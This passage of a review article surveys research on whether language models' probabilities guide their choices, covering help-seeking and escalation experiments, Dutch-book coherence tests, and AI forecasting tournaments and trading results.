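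Supplying scores worked less well with real questions. Even when the prompt stated the expected score from consulting the expert, all seven models asked more often with a 0.1-point deduction for asking than with none. In another experiment, on science questions, the researchers gave each of three models a table showing its calibrated confidence and the expected score from consulting. With the original wording, the table lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points, while unrelated text of the same length had much less effect. An experimenter who supplies numbers to make the choice easier may therefore change the beliefs the test is meant to measure.

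### Larger comparisons and training

The seven models don't represent all language models, because You and colleagues chose only models that asked for help between 5% and 95% of the time when an 80% accurate expert was free. They also ran a shorter version on 46 models from nine developers, including GPT-6 Sol. At the highest cost, 28 of the 46 clearly asked for help more than 5% of the time, and 16 of those asked more than half the time, so the failure is common but not universal. Models gave their answers in different ways, so small differences between them mean little.

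You and colleagues then trained three of the small models to choose the option with the higher expected score. This reduced their average regret on new questions by 59% to 87%, but the models became less consistent across offers of equal value. For example, an expert who is right 80% of the time and costs 0.1 points is worth as much as one who is right 95% of the time and costs 0.25. The researchers presented such offers in groups of three. Before training, the models failed to make the same choice all three times in 5–10% of groups. After training, this rose to 11–31%.

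The increase in inconsistency is less damaging than it looks. The untrained models rarely changed their choice when the value of help moved slightly above or below their confidence, and a model that ignores the terms will make the same choice on equivalent offers. Still, a model that compared expected scores would have responded to the terms and stayed consistent.

### Handing a decision to a human

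In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case to a human. The prompt usually included a simple rule and its accuracy, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

Every model escalated less as the stated accuracy rose. This is a clearer response to a stated probability than You and colleagues found, perhaps because the number described the model's own option rather than the expert's. But the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely. It was 53% for GPT-5 mini, while the fitted line for Llama 3.3 70B predicts escalation more than half the time even at a stated accuracy of 100%.

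DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used these curves to infer the models' confidence when the prompt didn't state an accuracy. If a model escalates 30% of cases both when the stated accuracy is 85% and when none is stated, they infer that its confidence in being right is 85%. This resembles using bets on known chances to interpret bets on unknown events. The inferred averages ranged from 76% to 97%, compared with actual accuracies of 75% to 80%. GPT-5 mini seemed well calibrated, at 80% inferred and 78% actual, but its inferred confidence on particular kinds of cases ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. The method assumes that leaving out the accuracy affects only the model's belief, but a model might also escalate because it has learned to be careful when a prompt contains little information.

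The researchers also told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating. A model should then act when 4(1 − p) is less than 1, where p is its accuracy, so it should act whenever its accuracy is above 75%. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly in 62.0% of cases with neither costs nor reasoning, 63.9% with costs alone, 61.9% with reasoning alone and 78.8% with both. GPT-5 mini reached 87.1% with costs and more reasoning. Switching reasoning off may therefore explain part of the failure in You and colleagues' main experiment.

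After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly almost every time, including on a kind of decision it had not been trained on. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt, its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracies to use in the calculation. It had learned to calculate with a number from the prompt rather than with its own confidence.

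### Tests that can't change the decision

Some current models weigh the value of a test against its cost. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 simulated collaborations with explicit rules for each partner's reliability and each action's cost, so they could calculate the best choice at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of them.

Most of the other six models bought too many tests. In 32 scenarios no available test was worth its price, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. Another test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, and every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it.

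Misjudging a partner's reliability could make a worthless test seem useful. In a separate set of scenarios, Chu and Huang supplied the exact probabilities to see how much this helped. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight errors but made five new ones, so false beliefs about the partners were not the only problem.

The form in which information was offered also affected the models' choices. In seven scenarios, paying for an audit was the best first move, and Sonnet 5 bought it every time. In seven matching scenarios, it could have learned about its partners through the work itself, for example by relying on a single adviser to see whether the advice was good. It chose the option with the lower immediate cost every time. If it had chosen based on the value of information, it would have paid for the information in both forms.

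### Deciding when the evidence is enough

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models 1,050 medical cases, one observation at a time. At each step, a model could wait for more evidence or submit a final diagnosis. Each time, the researchers also used a copy of the conversation to measure the token probabilities of ten possible diagnoses.

Qwen3-8B answered before the evidence was sufficient in 99.1% of cases. Larger models usually waited longer, but reasoning led all seven models tested with it to answer early in at least 94% of cases. Blocking early answers until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy in those cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. The models had passed up valuable evidence even though the task did not penalize waiting.

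They may still have acted on their beliefs. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B was right in only 11% of the cases it answered, and its calibration error was about 90 percentage points, so its measured confidence must have been close to 100%. An agent that sure of its diagnosis would see almost no value in waiting, so the model's choice fits its confidence, even though that confidence was wrong. But as with other token probabilities after reasoning, this measured confidence may mainly reflect commitment to an answer the model has already reached.

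Other results are harder to explain by belief. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave no diagnosis in 39% of cases, although a guess could only have improved its score. Changing the order of the early evidence changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases across the nine models. Many outcomes differed even when both orderings reached the point of sufficient evidence and the model's probabilities there were nearly the same.

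In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) asked models whether they had enough information and compared the token probabilities of "answer" and "seek". They checked the probability of "answer" against how often the model answered correctly from the same evidence. When a question required three linked facts and the model had only the first two, the probability of "answer" was 0.71, but only 6% of the model's answers were right. Before training, the models became more inclined to answer with every relevant paragraph, whether or not it made the question answerable. Training on the measured success rates lowered the 0.71 to 0.16. The probability of "answer" is also the model's inclination to answer, so the comparison tests whether that inclination is accurate, not whether a separate belief guides it.

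### Asking the user

Answering a clarifying question takes the user's time, but many experiments on such questions don't state a charge for asking them. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions such as "Who was the president?", whose answer depends on the year. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous. But when they were simply given the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

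Su and Cardie describe this as knowing without showing, but the evidence that the models recognised the ambiguity is weak. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so the request for a judgement may have prompted the doubt. The models also had no stated reason to think that asking would earn more than guessing.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, told models to ask if they were unsure. Each model saw three grids of coloured squares and had to pick the one a person had described. GPT-5 mini asked about 6% of the easy items and 17% of the harder ones. Without the option to ask, it had been right on 71% of the items it later asked about, compared with 91% overall. When sampled repeatedly on those items, it still gave the same answer 96% of the time, so its questions revealed difficulty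 that repeated sampling largely missed.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked questions about 24% of items, and whether it asked had little relation to an item's difficulty. Only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task, and a human's replies didn't improve its accuracy. A model's decision to ask should depend on both how unsure it is and whether the reply will help. A model that asks useless questions may therefore be unsure but making a poor choice by asking.

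### When outside code makes the choice

Medical benchmarks increasingly put prices on tests, but the total cost shows little about what a model believes. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) charges $300 per visit, estimates the price of each test, and measures performance by both total cost and accuracy. In *MedAction* (2026), training raised a Qwen model's accuracy on 100 hard cases from 46% to 70%, while the average cost of its tests rose from $841 to $1,011. To learn whether the model buys tests because it is unsure, an experimenter would also need its diagnostic probabilities before each purchase.

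In other systems, an algorithm, rather than the model, decides whether to buy information. Dong and colleagues have a model state probabilities for what the user wants and predict the replies to possible questions. An algorithm then computes the value of each question, subtracts its cost and decides whether to ask. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, which is evidence that the stated probabilities are useful, but not that they guide the model's own choices. The algorithm made the decisions, as a program did when it decided whether to show a model's answers.

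The same applies to several diagnostic systems. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), the model simulates possible test results, and software uses them to pick the next test. *InfoGatherer* (2026) chooses questions with a separate network of evidence and stops at a preset level of confidence. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) adds a separate layer for deciding when a diagnosis is safe to accept. In *MoBayes* (2026), the language model has no access to the probabilities that determine when the consultation ends.

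Outside code can still provide a standard for judging a model's own choices. You et al. let eight models answer trivia questions or consult Qwen3-32B, then compared their choices with those of a program that used their calibrated stated confidence. With the same candidate answers available, the program earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models. But a program that replaced the confidence in each answer with the model's average accuracy gained just as much, 0.185 to 0.276 points. The improvement therefore came from correctly weighing the possible gains and losses in points, and is no evidence that the models' stated confidence identified which answers were doubtful.

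## Looking for sure losses across many forecasts

An experimenter can also compare a model's probabilities with each other, without offering it any choice. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and a model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.4 and "A or B" 0.8. The last number should be 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Someone who could trade at the model's numbers would pay 0.8 for a ticket that pays 1 if "A or B" happens, and would sell similar tickets on A and B for 0.5 and 0.4:

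| What happens | Sales minus purchase | Received on "A or B" | Paid out on A and B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers the idea. The trade is imaginary, so the experimenter needs only the three numbers and the logical relation between the events, and doesn't have to get the model to bet or wait for an outcome.

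### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities, used as betting prices, allows a Dutch book (a combination of bets that wins for certain) exactly when no probability distribution fits all of them. Probabilities that fit a distribution are called coherent. Coherent probabilities don't allow a Dutch book because every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under the distribution, and a profit that averages zero can't be positive in every case.

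With many forecasts, a winning combination is hard to spot. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the best one with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity within linear limits. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, b_i the stake on it (negative for a bet against it), and M_ij a number that is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise. The largest guaranteed profit is

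$$\ell(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_j\ \sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i)$$

The program searches for the set of bets with the highest worst-case profit. It limits the total stake to 1, because otherwise doubling every bet would double the profit. The trade in the example has a total stake of 3, so its profit per unit staked is 0.1/3, or about 0.033.

The same number measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Moving each of them by 0.033, to 0.467, 0.367 and 0.833, makes them coherent, and no smaller adjustment would.

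### Early findings

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA-2 models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for instance P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B). The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as they do for people, and the deviations were smaller for the larger models.

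One explanation that they favour is a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a judge has a coherent underlying probability θ, draws N imagined samples from it, and combines them with a prior of strength β that is centred on one half. The average answer is

$$\frac{N\theta+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

With N = 8 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 1/3 becomes an answer of 0.367. If three exclusive outcomes cover every possibility and each has probability 1/3, the answers sum to 1.1 even though the underlying credences are coherent. The answers for an event and its negation would still sum to 1.

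*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tested whether GPT-4o mini's forecasts of events were consistent with its forecasts of their negations. The model failed in 43% of cases. Software that repeatedly adjusted the forecasts cut the failure rate to 9%, so a set of forecasts may be coherent because of a program outside the model.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar gave models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

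The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's 14 answers coherent would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average. Rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

More capable models aren't always more coherent. GPT-OSS-120B dates from August 2025, but it did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it as their main model because it looked coherent in early tests on other data, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance in this sample. However, they ran every model at its provider's default reasoning setting, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

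More coherent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between guaranteed profit and Brier score. Some connection is expected, because any incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative with a better Brier score whatever happens. In the example with A and B, moving to the nearest coherent numbers lowers the sum of the three squared errors by 0.0033 in all three outcomes. This improvement grows with the square of the adjustment, so small inconsistencies hardly affect accuracy. This helps explain why guaranteed profits differed by a factor of about 100 while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A coherent forecaster can still be inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

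The profit a bettor could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. Part of this increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the maximum guaranteed profit. The profit also rose when Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events the same but chose more closely related ones, though those sets contained an extra equation that the model's probabilities could violate. A test with a few simple events will therefore understate a model's incoherence.

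Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had a larger effect, in some cases raising the profit tenfold. One of the worst was the user's remark that "my gut says the probability is around 70%". If a model would otherwise give an event 30% and its negation 70%, and it moves each answer halfway to the user's figure, the two will add up to 120%. This is partly excusable, because the user gives the figure for a different event in each session and the model may treat it as evidence. The remark "I had coffee this morning" also made the forecasts significantly less coherent, which is harder to excuse.

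### A model built to return probabilities

Jev, from the company TypeSafe, answers a yes-or-no question with a probability instead of text. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested it on 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three labels. For each label they asked whether it applied, whether it did *not* apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They put the same questions to Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched off. The table covers 480 pairs of a statement and its negation, whose probabilities should add up to 1:

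| Measure | Average distance from 1 | Average total | Both below 0.5 | Both above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 pair | 31 pairs |
| Qwen, token probability | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Qwen, stated probability | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 pairs | 47 pairs |

In 196 pairs of a statement and its negation, Qwen's token probabilities are so low that a bettor relying on them would refuse even-stakes bets on both. With coherent probabilities, at least one of the two bets would be expected to break even or better. Qwen's stated probabilities err in the opposite direction on average, so at least one of the two measures misrepresents whatever the model believes.

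Jev came closest to coherence, but random variation between repeated requests would explain a distance from coherence of only about 0.013. When Li and colleagues asked about the three labels separately, Jev's probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. A pull towards one half, as in the Bayesian Sampler, fits part of this pattern, since Jev gave single labels an average of 0.380 instead of 0.333, and "one of the other two" 0.624 instead of 0.667. But the wording must matter too, because Jev gave "not this label" 0.674, even though it describes the same event as "one of the other two".

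### One conversation or many

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related future events, using ten sets of questions to test each of three rules of probability. When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every model broke each rule in more than half of the sets. When all the questions were asked in one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in three of the 30 sets and Gemma 4 31B in one. Similarly, the guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all 14 events in one prompt.

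Filbry and colleagues conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but lack a lasting representation shared across conversations. Randomness is not the main cause of the incoherence, at least for GPT-OSS-120B, which gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Coherence within one conversation is weak evidence of a belief, because a model that has just written 0.7 for an event can subtract to get 0.3 for its negation.

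The same problem affects a comparison with people. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 questions about the 2020 US election that 553 people had answered before the vote. The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should add up to 1, and their sum was off by an average of 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated a combination of two results as likelier than one of its parts in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%. But GPT-5 had its last seven answers in context, and the six questions about single states came first, so it could have subtracted one candidate's probability from 1 to get the other's. By the time most of the combinations came up, its answers about single states were no longer in context, which may be why it made more mistakes there.

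### From probabilities to purchases

A model's probabilities may be coherent and still not influence its choices. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes two further tests that work like de Finetti's but use purchases. The first, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, checks whether some utility function could explain all of a model's choices, as Wang, Yao and colleagues' rationality index does. For example, a model that picks one basket of goods when it could have afforded another shouldn't pick the second when the first is cheaper.

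The second test, based on a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, checks whether a single credence and a single utility function together explain a model's choices. It assumes that the agent is risk-averse or risk-neutral. Suppose a model has 50 dollars to spend on tickets that pay 1 dollar if it rains and tickets that pay 1 dollar if it stays dry:

| Price, rain | Price, dry | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
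|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $0.50 | 60 | 40 |
| $0.40 | $0.60 | 35 | 60 |

At equal prices the model buys more rain tickets than dry tickets, so its credence in rain must be at least one half. When rain tickets become cheaper, it should still buy more of them, but it buys fewer, so no credence explains both purchases. Andrews measures the size of such a conflict by the smallest difference between purchases that one would have to ignore to remove it. Here one would have to ignore the difference between 60 tickets and 40, which gives a penalty of 1 − 40/60, or 1/3.

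Andrews knew of no one who had run this joint test on language models. The test would suit the question of functional credences well because it doesn't use the model's stated probabilities. If a model passed, an experimenter could work out which credences fit its purchases and check whether its stated probability was among them. The farmer whose money is worth more in a drought would still be a problem. A version of the test allows for him, but his purchases would no longer reveal his credence.

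### What incoherence shows about belief

A model whose forecasts expose it to a sure loss may still have credences but be bad at keeping them consistent. People have degrees of belief even though theirs are incoherent too. Christensen (1996) points out that an agent's degrees of belief may break the laws of probability, and that Dutch book arguments are meant to show what *ideally rational* belief requires.

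A language model may have different credences in different conversations. If one forecaster gives rain 0.6 and another gives dry weather 0.6, a trader can sell each of them a ticket that pays 1 if their forecast is right, collect 1.2 and pay out 1, but neither forecaster is incoherent. Miller (2022) reports in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* that Christensen and others see an agent who loses money through bets made at different times as more like two people who disagree. The comparison fits a model when its separate sessions lead it to reason differently, but fits less well when the sessions contain the same evidence and differ only in whether the question includes the word "not".

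A third possibility is that the measurement is at fault. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) note that a violation is evidence against the joint assumption that the beliefs are coherent and the measure captures them accurately. They measured confidence by answer frequency and compared two-step questions with their second steps alone. "Where was the director of Fight Club born?" can't be easier than "Where was David Fincher born?", yet a Qwen model's confidence was lower on the second step alone in 31% of cases. Some of these drops are probably noise, because with 16 samples per question, a frequency of 0.8 has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

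One can reply to all three defences that severe incoherence leaves no single credence to attribute. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". The first implies a credence of 0.11 in entailment and the second implies 0.58. A bet that gains 2 if the label is entailment and loses 1 otherwise is worth accepting at 0.58 but not at 0.11, so the attributed credences don't predict whether the model would take it.

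This objection is a good one when incoherence is severe, but it has little force against GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers to the basic stock questions were typically within a fraction of a percentage point of a coherent set. Incoherence limits how precisely an experimenter can attribute a credence, and the precision needed depends on the decision. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes, for statistical models that update on new data, between inconsistencies that change an action and those that don't. In the example with A and B, credences of 0.8 and 0.9 in "A or B" lead to the same action if the threshold is 1/3, but to different actions if it is 0.85.

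Passing the test proves even less than failing it. A program could pass all of Li and colleagues' checks without reading the text by giving every label a probability of 1/3 and every negation 2/3. In Yamin and colleagues' medical experiments, coherence also did not reliably predict whether models acted on their reports.

An experimenter could apply the same test to the model's choices to find out whether the fault lies in its reports or its beliefs. This would mean finding the matching probabilities for "entailment" and "not entailment". If these add up to 1 while the stated probabilities don't, the model has a usable credence that it reports badly. If they also fail to add up to 1, and the model handles known chances consistently, its choices don't support a single credence either.

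## Scoring forecasts of events that have not happened yet

A model's probabilities can be perfectly coherent but uninformative, so researchers compare them with what happened. The safest comparison uses events whose outcome nobody knew when the model made its forecast, because the model may have read about a past event in training or may find the result through a search.

Even a small amount of leakage can change which forecaster scores better. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a test on past questions in which the AIA Forecaster, an AI system, had a Brier score of 0.108. The median of a group of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.111, which is slightly worse. The system's developers estimated that leaks affected 1.65% of its search results. Learning the answer to about one question in 37 would be enough to produce its lead.

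In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed past events by having 12 models forecast 230 events from spring 2026 using only news articles dated up to the day of each forecast. Access to the news improved every model's Brier score, but even the best model (0.546) did worse than the market (0.498). Most of the events had several possible outcomes, which makes these scores higher than those for yes-or-no questions. Later models can take the same test without waiting for new events, but the results are reliable only if the articles are dated correctly and the model's training data ends before the events.

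### How a live tournament works

Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 173 AI systems, or bots, that forecast 297 questions in spring 2026, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March. Each question stayed open for only an hour and a half, so the bots had roughly the same news to work with. Ten professional forecasters answered a random sample of 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them.

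Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the other questions, since picking them on the shared ones would have favoured bots that were lucky there. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bot team's score is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

Zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better.

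Other tournaments use a market price as the baseline. A Brier score is hard to interpret without one, because an outcome can be very uncertain a week ahead and almost certain an hour before the event ends. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live benchmark on which several models were more accurate than the market long before an event. The market was more accurate near the end because it absorbed news faster, so the researchers excluded forecasts from the last three hours.

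Luck mostly determines which forecaster scores better on a single question. Suppose an event has an even chance of happening, the market prices it at 0.36, and an agent correctly says 0.50. The agent's Brier score is 0.25 either way. The market's is 0.41 if the event happens and 0.13 if it doesn't, so the agent wins by 0.16 half the time and loses by 0.12 the other half. Its average edge is only 0.02. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that an evaluator needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting an edge of this size, and roughly four times as many for an edge of 0.01. Related questions tend to resolve together, so they add less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

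### One score as many bets

In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish showed that a proper score averages a forecaster's losses over all decision thresholds. Suppose that acting costs t if the event doesn't happen, and failing to act costs 1 − t if it does. The threshold for acting is then t. If the event happens, someone who follows a forecast of p has failed to act at every threshold above p. If it doesn't happen, they have acted wrongly at every threshold below p. Adding up these losses with equal weight and doubling them gives

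$$\begin{aligned} \text{event happens: } & 2\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = (1-p)^2 \\ \text{event doesn't: } & 2\int_0^p t\,dt = p^2 \end{aligned}$$

which is the Brier score. Tan and colleagues built their training rewards from bets in the same way. Other proper scores weight the thresholds differently. The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, gives each threshold a weight of 1/(t(1−t)), so decisions that require near certainty count for much more.

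Two forecasts therefore lead to different choices only when the threshold for acting lies between them. If the threshold is 0.3 or 0.9, someone who follows a 0.7 forecast of rain makes the same choice as someone who follows a 0.5 forecast. If it is between 0.5 and 0.7, only the person following the 0.7 forecast acts. Because of these different choices, the 0.7 forecast's Brier score is 0.16 better than the 0.5 forecast's if it rains and 0.24 worse if it stays dry.

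However, the scorer places all of these bets on the forecaster's behalf. A good score shows that the reported number is informative and that people who acted on it would do well across a range of decisions, but not that the model itself would act on it.

### Standings in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best human teams. The newest Metaculus result comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December:

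| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 49% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 60%, and −0.26 if they gave it 59.8%. The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

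Bots also compete directly with people in the Metaculus Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting bots. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

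ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. In an earlier comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects to this fixed baseline in *Not So Fast*. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

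Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see a market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what a forecaster would score by submitting that price unchanged. The index in the table is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, so higher is better. The figures are for market questions as of 11 August 2026:

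| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the price when Dominus tested them individually.

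A model that copies the market price reports a well-informed number and may adopt it as its credence. If it does, any bet at that price has an expected value of zero for the model, so the experimenter would have to offer other odds to test whether the number guides the model's choices.

Models do much worse without current information. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the half that resolved after June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Answering every question with the overall share of Yes outcomes would have scored 0.216.

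Li and colleagues say these questions postdate the models' training data, but by the dates they give, this is true of only one of the four Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, so the model may have seen some of the answers. Its score of 0.189 was no better than the others', which suggests that memory helped little. Li and colleagues also conclude that better reasoning doesn't improve forecasts among frontier models. That is doubtful for models with access to news. In the spring Metaculus tournament, eight models each entered with standard and with higher reasoning, and all eight did better with the higher setting.

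### When the better forecast loses money

Prophet Arena measures profit as well as accuracy. For each market, a formula stakes one dollar on Yes if the model's probability is above the price and on No if it is below. Yang and colleagues use a simple example to show that the two measures can disagree. The true chance of an event is 0.6, and a Yes contract has a price of 0.50:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet | Expected profit per contract |
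|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2625 | No | −$0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | Yes | +$0.10 |

Schervish's result explains why the forecast of 0.45 loses money even though it is closer than 0.90 to the true probability of 0.6. The forecast of 0.45 leads to the wrong decision at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.6, and the forecast of 0.90 does so between 0.6 and 0.9. The Brier score counts all of these thresholds, but the market offers a bet only at 0.50, where 0.45 leads to the wrong decision and 0.90 to the right one.

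The price has an expected Brier score of 0.25, better than either forecast. If a forecast for a yes-or-no event is closer to the true chance than the price is, it must be on the same side of the price as the true chance, so betting according to the forecast makes money on average.

A forecaster whose probabilities are more accurate than market prices on average can still lose money betting on them. Suppose one event has a true chance of 0.9 and a price of 0.50, and the forecaster says 0.9. Two others each have a true chance of 0.05 and a price of 0.10, and the forecaster says 0.12 for both. The forecaster's average expected Brier score is about 0.05 better than the market's. But a dollar bet on the first event gains an expected 80 cents, and a dollar bet on each of the others loses an expected 50 cents, for a total expected loss of 20 cents. A fixed stake buys more contracts when the price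 is low, so small errors about unlikely events can lose a lot of money.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, solve this by making the number of contracts proportional to the disagreement with the market. With a forecast p, a price q and a true chance p*, buying 2(p − q) Yes contracts has an expected profit of

$$2(p-q)(p^*-q) = \left[(p^*-q)^2-(p^*-p)^2\right] + (p-q)^2$$

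The part in square brackets is the forecaster's edge over the market in expected Brier score, and the last term can't be negative. Ignoring fees, a positive total edge therefore guarantees a positive expected profit. In the example with three events, this rule gains about 32 cents. (A negative number of contracts means selling.)

The rule is useful to traders, but an experimenter shouldn't treat every departure from it as a mismatch between belief and choice. Gu and colleagues also give an example with three possible outcomes in which a forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market but loses an average of 28 cents on the dollar by following the Kelly criterion. Kelly stakes are still the best ones for an agent with logarithmic utility and the forecaster's credences, so an agent can lose money even when its bets match its beliefs.

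Prophet Arena's published results cover 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184 against the market's 0.187, but the difference was within the margin of error. Bets placed by the formula using GPT-5's probabilities returned an average of 94 cents per dollar staked. The same formula returned 90 cents using the market's own probabilities, so matching the market wasn't enough to break even. For newer models, Lightning Rod's *Prediction Market Betting* reports that the company's own Foresight V3 ranks first on Prophet Arena, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

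### Models that trade for themselves

In Prophet Arena the formula chooses the bets, so the return is a second way of scoring the forecasts and doesn't test the model's choices. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Arena*, let models trade on their own. From 12 January to 9 March 2026, six models each managed $10,000 of real money on the prediction market Kalshi, making decisions every 15 to 45 minutes. All of them lost money:

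| Model | Trades | Return on Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (test version) | 424 | −20.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% |

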